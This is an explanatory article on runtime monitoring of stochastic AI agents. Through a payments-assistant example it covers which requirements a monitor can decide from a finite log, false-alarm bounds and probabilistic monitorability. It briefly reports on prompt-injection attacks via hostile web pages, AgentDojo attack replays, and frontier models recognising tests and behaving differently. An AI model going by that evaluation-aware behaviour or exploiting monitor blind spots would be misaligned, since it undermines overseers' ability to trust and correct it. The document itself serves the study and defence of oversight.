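# Which Properties of Stochastic AI Agents Can Be Monitored at Runtime

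## What does a runtime monitor see, and what is it asked to decide?

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks systems as they run. A second program, the monitor, reads a record of the system's behaviour as it is produced and raises an alarm if the system breaks a requirement. Engineers first built monitors for conventional software, including that of NASA's spacecraft and rovers. Researchers now build them for AI agents, which are language models that can call tools to do things like read a mailbox, query a database or move money.

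Agents of this kind are partly random. Given the same task twice, an agent may ask for approval once and skip the question the next time. A monitor therefore has to judge a run whose remaining steps nobody can predict exactly, and how well it can do that depends on the requirement. Imagine a payments assistant, an agent that sends email and moves money for a firm's customers. The firm has seven requirements:

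- **R1:** the assistant makes no payment without prior approval.
- **R2:** the assistant files a report at some point.
- **R3:** a confirmation eventually follows every payment.
- **R4:** a confirmation follows every payment within ten steps.
- **R5:** no email discloses personal data to an outsider.
- **R6:** what the assistant tells one customer does not depend on another customer's records.
- **R7:** fewer than one run in a thousand breaks R1.

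All seven requirements could appear in the same policy document, but they apply to different things. R1 to R5 each concern a single run. R6 is a hyperproperty, a requirement on a set of runs taken together, because testing it means comparing what the agent tells a customer when someone else's records differ. R7 concerns a frequency.

### Events, prefixes and verdicts

A run is one execution of the agent, represented as a sequence of events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses four types of event: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. The monitors read only these events, not the model's internal reasoning. A run of the payments assistant might begin with a customer's request to pay an invoice (event 1), a lookup of the invoice (2), the amount returned (3), a request for approval (4), the customer's approval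 (5) and the payment (6). These six events are a prefix, the finite part of the run so far.

Someone must decide what counts as an event, and a careless choice can hide a violation. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) imagine an email agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then replies. If the log records only reading and sending, the run looks fine. They also describe an agent that hands a resource to a sub-agent. The same execution obeys or breaks a rule against acquiring a resource twice, depending on whether the log places the parent's release before or after the sub-agent's work.

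A property is a requirement on individual runs, and the theory treats it as the set of runs that satisfy it. R1 is the set of runs in which an approval comes before each payment. In the temporal logic that Kekatos and colleagues use, a rule of this form is written □ ∀p (pay(p) → ◆ approved(p)), which means that at every moment, for every payment p, if the agent makes p, then p was approved earlier.

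The runs in such a set are usually infinite. As Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, point out, a monitor nevertheless only ever has a finite prefix, and only some prefixes are definitive. That gives the monitor three verdicts. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, defines them by looking at all the ways in which the run could go on:

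- *violated*, if no continuation of the prefix satisfies the property (the prefix is then a bad prefix);
- *satisfied*, if every continuation does;
- *undecided*, if some do and some do not.

A verdict of violated or satisfied is permanent. If all continuations of a prefix violate the property, or all satisfy it, the same is true when the prefix grows, because every continuation of the longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one.

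After the six events above, R1 is undecided, since event 7 could be an unapproved payment. That would violate R1, and a later approval would not undo the violation. R2 stays undecided until the assistant files its report, and from then on it is satisfied whatever happens. R1 is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up in some bad prefix, while R2 is a co-safety property, for which the same is true of satisfaction and good prefixes. After the payment at event 6, R4 is violated if no confirmation arrives by event 16. R3 would still be undecided at that point, because the confirmation could come at any later event.

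These verdicts depend on whether sessions are treated as finite and which continuations the monitor must consider. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence and evaluates it as such. If a session has a recognisable last event, the monitor can decide R2 and R3 at that event, if not earlier. In the classical setting, the monitor knows nothing about the system, so "every continuation" includes sequences of events that the system cannot produce. A monitor with a model of the system can ignore those sequences. For example, if the bank closes the payment channel for the rest of the session, a monitor that knows this can declare R1 satisfied because no further payment is possible.

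In runtime verification, a property is monitorable if every prefix has some finite continuation that settles it. Since 2025, researchers have also used "monitorability" to mean whether a model's written reasoning lets a monitor catch misbehaviour (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*; Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable*). This second sense concerns how much the reasoning reveals about the model's behaviour and does not determine whether a finite prefix can settle a given requirement.

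### How monitoring differs from testing and proof

Before release, testers choose tasks, run the agent on them and score how it behaves in those runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, so good conduct in testing is weaker evidence about deployment than it looks. A runtime monitor checks the deployed run itself, when a customer's money may be at stake.

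In model checking, the standard automated form of proof, a program examines a mathematical model of the system to prove that all of its executions satisfy the property. The result is only as reliable as the model. Bollig distinguishes white-box systems, whose model accurately reflects the implementation, from gray-box systems, whose model deliberately leaves some details open, and black-box systems, which have no reliable model. Language models are close to black-box systems. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) considers formal verification of language models before deployment impractical because their reasoning is opaque, their behaviour is stochastic and their developers keep updating them.

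Monitoring needs no model, but its verdict covers only one run. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that issues refunds. Before release, an analyst can check whether the agent's configuration allows a refund before the returned goods arrive. A warning at this stage means that such a refund might happen. During a run, their monitor keeps a short list of established facts. If the agent calls the refund tool for an order whose return status is "not shipped", the monitor blocks the call, and the agent then asks for confirmation of the return.

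Dantas and colleagues judge runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents. In one study of a household agent, it cut unsafe actions by about 65%. They find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons, and they give seven of the field's nine principal claims their lowest rating for certainty of evidence.

### Chance, and choices without probabilities

Some of the uncertainty about a run comes from the model. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Developers can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software always take the most likely token. Even then, commercial models still give varying outputs, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM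 Inference* explains.

Small differences in tokens lead to differences between runs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), two runs of the same task often call the same tools in the same order but with different argument values. That may be harmless for R1, but a different value in the recipient field can be enough to violate R5. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) reports that a deployed retrieval system can also take different steps and reach a different answer when it gets the same query twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the variation across 60,000 runs and found a gap of up to 24.9 percentage points between an optimistic score, which counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and a pessimistic score, which counts it only if all of them succeed.

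Users, web pages and other agents make choices that have no known probabilities. For example, the payments assistant may open a web page on which an attacker has planted instructions, and there is no known probability that it will. This is called nondeterminism. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) uses a model that combines nondeterminism with chance. In each state of a Markov decision process, one or more actions are available, with no probabilities attached to the choice between them. Once an action is chosen, the next state follows at random with known probabilities. A scheduler is a rule that chooses every action based on the history so far, possibly at random.

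Once a scheduler is fixed, every finite path has a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose the payments assistant asks for approval with probability 0.95, the customer grants it with probability 0.8 under the chosen scheduler, and the assistant then pays with probability 0.99. The sequence "ask, approve, pay" has probability 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.75. Together, the probabilities of all finite paths define a distribution over runs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the same kind of model for language-model agents, with the interaction history as the state and the model's sampled output as the action.

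Without a scheduler there is no single distribution, so whether R7 holds can depend on how often the assistant meets hostile web pages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it makes an unapproved payment in 2% of runs that include a hostile page and in 0.01% of all other runs. If hostile pages appear in fewer than about 4.5% of runs, the overall rate stays below one in a thousand and R7 holds. If they appear more often, R7 fails, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Junges and colleagues cautiously compute risk under the worst scheduler, which in this example means a hostile page in every run and a violation rate of twenty in a thousand.

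### False alarms and missed alarms

With a complete log, an alarm for a rule like R1 is never wrong, because the monitor can check whether the prefix contains an approval of the payment. R5 is harder because it depends on what an email means, and a monitor may have to rely on clues. It can then raise an alarm on a compliant run (a false alarm) or fail to raise one on a violating run (a missed alarm).

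A deliberately poor monitor for R5 receives only the number of files attached to each email, not the email's contents. For simplicity, each run contains one email.

| Files attached | Share of compliant runs | Share of violating runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% |
| One | 20% | 30% |
| Several | 10% | 50% |

If the monitor raises an alarm whenever there is at least one file, it has a false-alarm rate of 30% and a missed-alarm rate of 20%, which add up to 50%. If it raises an alarm only when there are several files, the rates are 10% and 50%, which add up to 60%. No rule based on the number of files gets the sum below 50%.

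The reason is the total variation distance between the two columns, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that an observer can separate perfectly. Here the event with the largest difference is "at least one file", which has probability 0.8 in violating runs and 0.3 in compliant ones, so the distance is 0.5. Any alarm rule is triggered by some event. Its missed-alarm rate is 1 minus that event's probability in violating runs, and its false-alarm rate is the event's probability in compliant runs. The sum of the two rates is therefore 1 minus the difference between these probabilities, which is at least 1 minus the total variation distance. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) states this classical bound in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violating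 runs that a monitor blocks and the share of compliant runs that it lets through. Balanced accuracy is at most ½ plus half the distance.

A monitor can exceed this limit with better information, but not with better reasoning. Actual monitors may also fall well short of it. On cases Xu constructed with distance 1, a twenty-line program scored 100%, while nine language models used as monitors averaged 60.9%.

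The bound weighs both errors equally, but a firm may want to weigh them differently. Suppose one email in a thousand discloses personal data, so that 100,000 emails contain 100 disclosures. The broader rule catches 80 of them and raises 29,970 false alarms, while the stricter rule catches 50 and raises 9,990 false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute faced this trade-off with a monitor for cheating in its own evaluations. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, used cheating examples they had identified by hand to estimate how many cases it missed, and presented the resulting counts as lower bounds.

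Even R1 can produce wrong verdicts if the log is incomplete. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, through monitors for five general rules, one of which requires approval before a payment. In the banking tasks, the monitors flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs. The benign sample was small, with 123 runs across all four task areas, but the cause is fairly clear. The recorded runs contain no approval events, so the payment rule flags every payment, including legitimate ones.

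### In violation now, later, or how often

Suppose the payments assistant has just opened a hostile web page and has not yet paid anyone. A monitor can tell from the prefix alone that the run has not violated R1. Predicting whether it will do so later requires a model of how the agent behaves, and the result is a probability, which is 2% on the invented figures above. Junges and colleagues define the risk of a state in this predictive sense, for example as the chance of a crash within a fixed number of steps.

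The prefix of a single run gives almost no evidence of how often the assistant's runs break R1. The run may end without an unapproved payment even though R7 is false. It may also end with one even though R7 is true, because R7 allows violations if they are rare enough. Estimating the rate requires many runs and some assumption about the users and web pages the assistant will encounter in them.

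## Which properties can be decided from a finite prefix?

A complete log records payments, approvals, reports and confirmations as events, so a monitor can check R1 to R4 without interpreting what anyone wrote. But the four requirements differ in what a finite prefix can decide. No finite prefix can show that R3 has been satisfied or violated.

### Safety, co-safety and deadlines

R1 is a safety property, so every run that violates it has a bad prefix. R2 is a co-safety property, so every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, after which every possible continuation also satisfies R2. Much of the theory assumes that runs never end, and this section starts with that case because it is the easiest.

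Neither requirement belongs to both classes. R1 isn't a co-safety property, since even an assistant that has complied so far could make an unapproved payment next. R2 isn't a safety property. A run in which the assistant never files a report violates it, but no prefix of that run is bad, because the assistant could still file one.

R3 is neither a safety nor a co-safety property, because every prefix can be continued in a way that satisfies R3 and in a way that violates it. If a confirmation follows for every open payment and the assistant makes no more payments, the run satisfies R3. If the assistant makes one more payment and no confirmation ever follows, the run violates R3. R3 therefore has no good or bad prefixes. *Monitorability under assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) uses an abstract version of the same requirement, "every request is followed by an acknowledgement", as its standard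 example of a property that a monitor can never decide.

R4, by contrast, is a safety property because it sets a deadline. Any run that breaks R4 contains a payment followed by ten events without a confirmation, and the prefix ending with the tenth event is bad. If one confirmation covers all open payments, a machine with twelve states can monitor R4: one state for "nothing open", ten to count the steps since the oldest open payment, and one for "violated".

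The deadline makes R4 stricter than R3. If the payment is event 6 and the confirmation is event 17, the run satisfies R3 but breaks R4. A longer deadline doesn't make the two equivalent. If the first confirmation takes one step, the second two, the third three, and so on, the run satisfies R3 but eventually misses every fixed deadline.

The difference also has a geometric description, which goes back to Alpern and Schneider in the 1980s. Two runs are considered close if they share a long prefix. Safety properties are then the closed sets, which means that if compliant runs come arbitrarily close to some run, that run is compliant too. R3 does not meet this condition. A run in which the assistant pays at event 1 and no confirmation ever arrives violates R3, but compliant runs come arbitrarily close to it, because for every number *n*, some compliant run agrees with it for *n* events and contains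 the confirmation afterwards.

Alpern and Schneider called a property a liveness property if every prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. R2 and R3 are both liveness properties. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the rule "make no unapproved payment, and file a report at some point" splits into R1 (safety) and R2 (liveness), and a monitor can only report violations of R1.

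### Prefixes from which no verdict can come

The three verdicts of the previous section come from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's work on temporal logic in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. They argue that a monitor with only "true" and "false" would mislead its users. Their example is a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its initialisation function. A similar rule for the payments assistant would be that it makes no payment before the customer's identity check. Until a payment or an identity check occurs, the rule is neither kept nor broken. If the payment comes first, the rule is permanently broken, and if the check comes first, it is permanently satisfied.

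Bauer and colleagues show how to translate any formula of linear temporal logic into a finite-state machine that outputs one of the three verdicts after each event. The machine is the smallest deterministic one that can do this, and it outputs a conclusive verdict as soon as the prefix is good or bad. When they tried the method on specifications from real projects, almost all of the resulting monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

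A property can be undecided in two different ways, though. After six events, R1 is undecided, and the next event might violate it. R3 is undecided too, but no finite continuation can decide it, so the monitor could shut down without losing anything. Researchers call a prefix *ugly* if no finite continuation of it is good or bad, and every prefix is ugly for R3. The term also appears in the title of a paper by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*

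In 2006 Pnueli and Zaks proposed the definition on which most later work builds. A property is monitorable *after a prefix s* if *s* has a finite continuation *r* such that the combined prefix *sr* is good or bad. In other words, *s* is not ugly. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, point out that this defines monitorability only relative to a prefix, and that later authors have turned it into a definition for whole properties in two ways:

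- A property is *strongly* monitorable if it is monitorable after every prefix, so that no prefix is ugly.
- A property is *weakly* monitorable if it is monitorable after at least one prefix.

The strong version is the usual one, and "monitorable" on its own refers to it here. Aceto and colleagues think Pnueli and Zaks probably had the weak version in mind, because Pnueli and Zaks called a property non-monitorable only if no prefix could lead to a verdict.

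For example, suppose the firm applies R3 only to sessions that open with a business customer's login. If the first event is a private customer's login, the rule is satisfied whatever happens next. If it is a business customer's login, the prefix is ugly. The rule is therefore weakly but not strongly monitorable, and there is no reason to keep monitoring after the first event.

### Why safety properties are monitorable

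The proof is short. Let *P* be a safety property and *s* any prefix. Either some continuation of *s* violates *P* or none does.

1. If none does, every continuation satisfies *P*, so *s* itself is good.
2. If some continuation violates *P*, the resulting run has a bad prefix, by the definition of safety. If that bad prefix is longer than *s*, it is a finite continuation of *s* that settles *P*. If it is no longer than *s*, then *s* is already bad.

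Either way *s* is not ugly. Swapping "good" and "bad" gives the proof for co-safety properties.

The proof provides a continuation that would settle the property, but the actual run may never take it. R1 is monitorable even though its monitor stays undecided forever if the assistant behaves well. This definition leaves out probabilities, which determine how likely a run is to reach a verdict.

Properties built from monitorable properties with "and", "or" and "not" are also monitorable. Henzinger and Saraç prove this by extending a prefix until it settles one property and then extending it again until it settles the other. The combination of R1 and R2 is therefore monitorable, although it is neither a safety nor a co-safety property.

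The definition is sometimes too broad. A policy that combines R1 with R3 is strongly monitorable because, after any prefix, an unapproved payment would violate it. Yet the monitor will never report a missing confirmation. A firm should therefore check each rule separately, since its policy document can be monitorable as a whole and still contain rules that nobody can monitor.

### Why the definitions disagree

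Some authors reserve "monitorable" for safety properties, or for a subset of them. The combination of R1 and R2 is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition but not under this narrower one. Aceto and colleagues trace such disagreements to differences in what monitors must guarantee. They require every monitor to be sound, meaning that its permanent verdicts are never wrong, and then consider additional guarantees. Fewer properties are monitorable as the required guarantees get stronger.

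| What a sound monitor can promise | Properties that qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It reports every violation and every satisfaction | Only trivial ones, if a run may stop anywhere | "Any run is acceptable" |
| It reports every violation | Safety | R1 |
| It reports every satisfaction | Co-safety | R2 |
| A verdict always remains possible | Strongly monitorable | R1 and R2 combined |
| A verdict is possible on some runs | Weakly monitorable | R3 for business customers only |
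| Nothing further | All | R3 |

The top row is strict because a run that may stop at any point may stop before the first event. That empty run either satisfies the property or violates it, so a monitor that reports every satisfaction and violation must give its verdict before anything has happened. The verdict is permanent, so it holds for all runs. The restriction is weaker when runs are certain to continue. A rule about the first event alone, such as "the session opens with a login", then gets a definite verdict on every run.

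Aceto and colleagues also found an error in a frequently cited framework by Falcone and co-authors, who had claimed that one of their definitions covers exactly the safety and co-safety properties. The definition also covers "success occurs infinitely often", which cannot be decided from any finite prefix.

Another option is to let the monitor revise its verdict. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Bauer and colleagues replace "undecided" with two provisional verdicts, one for prefixes that may become violations and one for prefixes that may prove compliant. A monitor for R3 could then show a warning while a payment is open and clear it when the confirmation arrives. Every property becomes monitorable in this sense. The warning may well be useful to an operator, but it does not prove a violation, however long it lasts.

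### Testing a requirement before deployment

Software can check whether a requirement is monitorable before anyone builds a monitor for it, when the requirement is written as a Büchi automaton. This is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite run and accepts it if the machine can pass through certain marked states infinitely often. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025) report in *Time for Timed Monitorability* that deciding strong monitorability is PSPACE-complete for these automata. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

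The hardness comes from a construction by Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz. It starts with a machine that accepts or rejects each finite sequence of events, and adds a new event, #. The property depends on the sequence before the first #. If the machine accepts that sequence, anything may follow. If the machine rejects it, # must occur infinitely often. A run without any # satisfies the property. If the machine accepts every sequence, all runs satisfy the property, so it is trivially monitorable. If the machine rejects even one sequence, that sequence followed by # is an ugly prefix, so the property is not monitorable. A test for monitorability would therefore also decide whether the machine accepts every sequence, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. This should not be a problem for the payments firm, because its rules need only a handful of states.

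Real deadlines usually refer to time, which complicates monitoring. Suppose the firm changes the deadline in R4 from ten events to ten minutes. The change helps in one respect. If the assistant freezes four events after a payment, the tenth event never comes, so a monitor that counts events never reports the violation. A monitor with a clock can report it once ten minutes have passed.

Grosen and colleagues study timed automata, which add such clocks to finite-state machines. If the automaton is deterministic, so that each timed event leads to exactly one next state, an algorithm can decide both strong and weak monitorability. If it is nondeterministic, and accepts a run whenever some choice of transitions works, no algorithm can decide either in general. This is because a monitor can return the verdict "satisfied" only after establishing that the automaton accepts every continuation, which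 is undecidable for nondeterministic timed automata. An algorithm can still decide whether the verdict "violated" is reachable within a given number of events. How an engineer writes a timed rule can therefore determine whether software can analyse it.

For deterministic automata, the algorithms can also compute the minimum time until a verdict. One of the paper's examples requires an event to occur between 20 and 40 time units after the start. At time 5.1, after an unrelated event, the monitor can calculate that satisfaction is at least 14.9 units away and violation at least 34.9, so it doesn't need to check again before time 20. If both numbers are infinite, no verdict is possible and the monitor can stop.

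### What changes when runs end

Sessions of the payments assistant end when the assistant finishes its task or the surrounding software stops it after a set number of steps. If the log records a stop event, every property becomes monitorable, because after any prefix the session could stop immediately, and the monitor could then check the requirement against the whole run. Aceto and colleagues remark that monitorability is less relevant in this setting.

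R1, R3 and R4 differ in when a monitor can detect a violation. Suppose sessions last at most 200 events and the assistant makes a payment at event 6 that nobody ever confirms. R4 is violated at event 16. If the session uses its whole budget, a monitor for R3 has to wait until event 200, which is 194 events after the payment. The step budget is in effect R3's deadline. R1 needs no deadline because an unapproved payment itself completes the bad prefix.

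A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict before the budget runs out. Suppose filing a report takes at least three events: collecting the figures, drafting and submitting. If the assistant hasn't started by the end of event 198, it has only two events left, so R2 is already violated. A monitor that is given the budget but not the minimum length of a report would detect the violation only at event 200.

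Because sessions can end, the firm must also define its rules more exactly. If the assistant pays at event 6 and the session stops at event 9 without a confirmation, the firm must decide whether that breaks R4. The ten steps have not passed, but no confirmation will come. If this counts as a violation, the monitor can report it only once it sees the stop event, since a confirmation could otherwise have arrived at event 10. And if a crash can end a session without leaving a stop event, the monitor can't distinguish a session that has ended from a slow one. It then needs a time-out, which turns the rule into a timed one.

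A guarantee that the verdict will come "eventually" is weak for a similar reason. Bollig gives the example of a system in which a hidden error always produces a visible symptom, but only after some number of ordinary-looking steps. A monitor is certain to detect every error, but there is no upper limit on how long detection can take.

### Knowledge about the environment

An assumption is a fact that rules out some runs, such as a step budget or the closed payment channel in the previous section. Henzinger and Saraç represent an assumption as the set *A* of runs that can occur, and the monitor considers only continuations in *A*.

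Suppose the firm knows that its bank either confirms a payment within 30 events or never sends another confirmation. If 30 events pass after a payment without a confirmation, R3 is violated, because none can follow. R3 is therefore a safety property under this assumption, and Henzinger and Saraç prove that any property that is safe under an assumption is also monitorable under it. The 30-event limit describes the bank's behavior, so the firm gets a usable deadline without imposing a stricter rule on the assistant.

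Their own example uses a weaker assumption, which for the payments assistant would be that the confirmation service fails and never recovers if the assistant makes a second payment before the first has been confirmed. Two payments in a row after any prefix would then show that R3 is violated, so R3 is monitorable. But if the assistant makes one payment and then waits, the monitor still cannot reach a verdict.

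More knowledge can also make a property less monitorable. The combination of R1 and R3 was monitorable only because an unapproved payment could always violate it. If the firm installs a payment system that makes unapproved payments impossible, only R3 remains, and no prefix settles it. The firm is no worse off, because the monitor has lost only verdicts about something that can no longer happen. The loss of monitorability has more to do with how the term is defined than with the payment system. Safety and co-safety, by contrast, are preserved under any stronger assumption.

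Every property is safe under some assumption. Henzinger and Saraç construct one by excluding the runs that violate the property but have no bad prefix. For R3, the resulting assumption is that every payment is eventually confirmed, which is R3 itself. A useful assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as the bank's contract or the software's permission settings.

Assumptions can also make monitors simpler. Suppose payments must never outnumber approvals, and approvals must never outnumber requests. A monitor needs two counters, one for each condition. If the approval software already guarantees the second condition, the monitor needs only one counter.

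If the assumption is false, the monitor can give a permanent verdict that is wrong. For example, if the bank sends a confirmation after 31 events, the monitor will already have reported "violated". Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, note that a monitor built on assumptions can also check whether the run follows them. Here it would detect the late confirmation and could stop relying on the assumption, but only after the false alarm.

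### Whether a program can recognise the bad prefixes

So far a verdict has depended on which continuations exist, but a program may be unable to determine whether a prefix is bad. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) considers a set of forbidden prefixes which, like bad prefixes, remain forbidden however they continue. An exact monitor stops a run just before it becomes forbidden and never stops a permitted one. The paper proves that such a monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden prefixes is decidable, meaning that some program always halts and correctly answers whether a given prefix is in the set. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider had earlier placed a corresponding condition on security monitors.

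A program that decides the set of forbidden prefixes can serve as the monitor, which proves one direction. For the other direction, if an exact monitor exists, we can decide whether a prefix is forbidden by feeding it to the monitor one event at a time. The prefix is forbidden if the monitor stops the run at some point, and permitted otherwise. This procedure always finishes because the prefix is finite and the monitor always returns a result.

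If the set of permitted prefixes is undecidable, every monitor that stops all forbidden runs must also reject infinitely many permitted prefixes. If it rejected only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions, and the corrected monitor would decide the set.

R1 and R4 easily meet the condition. A program can scan a prefix for a payment without an earlier approval, or count the events since a payment. More generally, an exact monitor exists whenever the violation is an action from a fixed list and the monitor observes all actions and can stop any of them.

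The condition can fail when a violation depends on what a text would do if run. Suppose the payments assistant may send scripts to customers, and the firm forbids any script that would ever delete a file. For any program *q*, one can write a script that first runs *q* internally and then deletes a file. This script breaks the rule exactly if *q* finishes. An exact monitor for outgoing scripts would therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a more concrete example. A program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when he wrote in November 2026.

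If the script runs on the firm's own machines, a monitor can watch it and stop it if it tries to delete a file, without having to predict whether it will. If the script runs on a customer's computer, the firm has to judge the script by its text before sending it.

A time limit restores decidability. A program can determine whether a script deletes a file in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct must run for essentially the whole limit on some programs. In his simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some self-referential ones, the hard cases were adversarial rather than typical. This is reassuring for ordinary use, but less so for an agent that reads web pages where attackers can plant instructions.

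R5, the rule against disclosing personal data, may be perfectly enforceable despite the theorem. If R5 means that no email may contain an entry from the firm's customer database, a program can search for the entries, so the rule is decidable. Even with a subtler definition, email systems limit the size of messages, so there are finitely many possible emails, and some finite table correctly classifies all of them. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy no algorithm can produce a correct classifier for every length limit, but they add that this doesn't rule out a correct classifier for any particular system.

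Their results also don't set a lower bound on the average error rate. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of texts accounts for, for example, 99.9% of the probability. A filter that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. But to find such a filter, somebody must first classify the texts correctly. For R5, this requires the firm to specify exactly which emails count as disclosing personal data. Until it does, there is no definite set of prefixes to which the theorem can apply.

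## Does randomness in the agent change what can be decided?

Suppose the payments assistant makes a payment and a million events go by without a confirmation. A monitor for R3 is still undecided, because the confirmation could come next. Anyone reading the log would have concluded long before that no confirmation was coming, because a working bank doesn't take that long. That conclusion rests on probabilities, which the previous section's definitions don't include. Whether a monitor can reach it too depends on what its designer knows about the agent and the bank.

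### An agent with unknown probabilities

In *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2022) model the agent as a Markov chain, which emits an event in each state and moves to a next state at random, with fixed probabilities. The monitor observes only the events and has no information about the probabilities.

A monitor is *probabilistically sound* if, in every Markov chain, it is no more likely to report a violation than a violation is to occur, and no more likely to report satisfaction than the property is to hold. It is *probabilistically complete* for violations if, in every Markov chain, it is at least as likely to report a violation as one is to occur.

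Aceto and colleagues prove that a monitor is probabilistically sound if and only if it is sound in the classical sense, and that the same is true of completeness. This holds even though the probabilistic definitions look much weaker. They only compare two totals, so in a given chain a monitor could miss some violations, raise equally many false alarms, and still pass.

The reason is that the definition covers every Markov chain. An unsound monitor reports a violation on some run that satisfies the property (or the reverse), and one of these chains emits exactly that run with probability 1. In that chain, the monitor reports a violation with probability 1, while the probability of a violation is 0. The proof for completeness uses a chain whose only run is a violation that the monitor misses.

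For example, a monitor for R3 might raise an alarm if a payment has gone unconfirmed for 1,000 events. In one possible chain, the bank always sends the confirmation on the 1,001st event after the payment, so every run sets off the alarm even though it satisfies R3.

Tolerating some errors doesn't help. Aceto and colleagues let the probability of an alarm exceed that of a violation by a constant factor, but if a violation has probability 0, an alarm must too. They also try requiring only that a minimum share of alarms be correct. In the chain that emits a single compliant run, no alarm is correct, so the monitor fails even if the minimum is 1%.

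The theorem also shows that a known result holds for stochastic agents. The only properties that always get a definite and correct verdict are those that depend on a fixed number of events at the start of the run.

A monitor can rule out a bank that always waits exactly 1,001 events only if its designer is willing to assume that no bank does this. A weak assumption may be enough. Suppose the firm knows that, whenever a payment is open, a confirmation arrives at each step with a probability of at least 1%. The probability that the payment is still open after *n* steps is then at most 0.99ⁿ, which tends to 0. R3 therefore holds with probability 1, and the monitor could report this before the first event. Aceto and colleagues conclude that a monitor can go beyond the classical limits only if it has some information about the system or makes random choices of its own.

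### A known model with hidden states

A firm is more likely to know that a service usually works but sometimes doesn't. Suppose the confirmation service is down throughout 1% of sessions. In all others, it confirms an open payment with a probability of 10% at each step. The log doesn't record whether the service is working. This is a hidden Markov chain, a random process whose states an observer can't see directly. The observer sees only its outputs, which here are the events in the log.

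If such a chain has finitely many states, then with probability 1 a run eventually enters a group of states that it can never leave, and it visits every state in that group infinitely often. Such a group is called a bottom strongly connected component, but we will call it a "final component".

To apply this to R3, an analyst combines the model with a small machine that tracks whether a payment is open. Assume every session contains at least one payment. If the service is down, the run ends up in a component where a payment is open at every step, so R3 is violated. If the service works, the final component includes states with no open payment, and the run keeps returning to them, so R3 is satisfied. Every final component is either good or bad for R3, and the monitor has to determine which kind the run will end up in.

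In 2011 Sistla, Žefran and Feng proposed calling a system in this setting monitorable if, for every ε > 0, some monitor raises an alarm on at least a fraction 1 − ε of bad runs and at most a fraction ε of good runs. The designer of a monitor can then make both error rates as small as desired, though not necessarily zero.

With the confirmation service, R3 is monitorable under this definition, although it has no bad prefixes. A monitor can raise an alarm once the first payment has gone unconfirmed for *n* steps. It then catches every session in which the service is down and raises a false alarm in a fraction 0.9ⁿ of the others. Waiting 66 steps brings the false-alarm rate below one in a thousand, and waiting 132 steps brings it below one in a million. However, an alarm no longer proves a violation, because the confirmation may still arrive at step 140, after the monitor has given a permanent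 verdict.

### When the two error rates can go to zero

*Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2016) shows that a system is monitorable if and only if two hidden Markov chains constructed from its model have a total variation distance of 1. The model's final components are marked as good or bad. One chain produces each event sequence with its probability among bad runs, and the other with its probability among good runs.

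By the bound in the first section, the two error rates add up to at least 1 minus the distance, so both can approach 0 only if the distance is 1.

For the other direction, suppose the distance is 1. Then some event has probability 1 in bad runs and 0 in good ones. This event may depend on the whole infinite run, as "the long-run share of verified payments is 60%" does. But events that depend on finitely many steps can approximate it as closely as desired, so for every ε > 0 there is a length *k* and a set of prefixes of that length with probability at least 1 − ε in bad runs and at most ε in good ones. The monitor waits for *k* steps and raises an alarm if the prefix is in the set.

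R3 is a requirement on logged events, so no complete log both satisfies and violates it. The event "the log violates R3" has probability 1 among violating runs and 0 among satisfying ones, so the distance is 1. The same is true of R1, R2 and R4. The condition therefore implies that a monitor with complete logs can decide all four requirements with error rates as low as the firm likes, provided the firm has a correct model of the agent and its environment.

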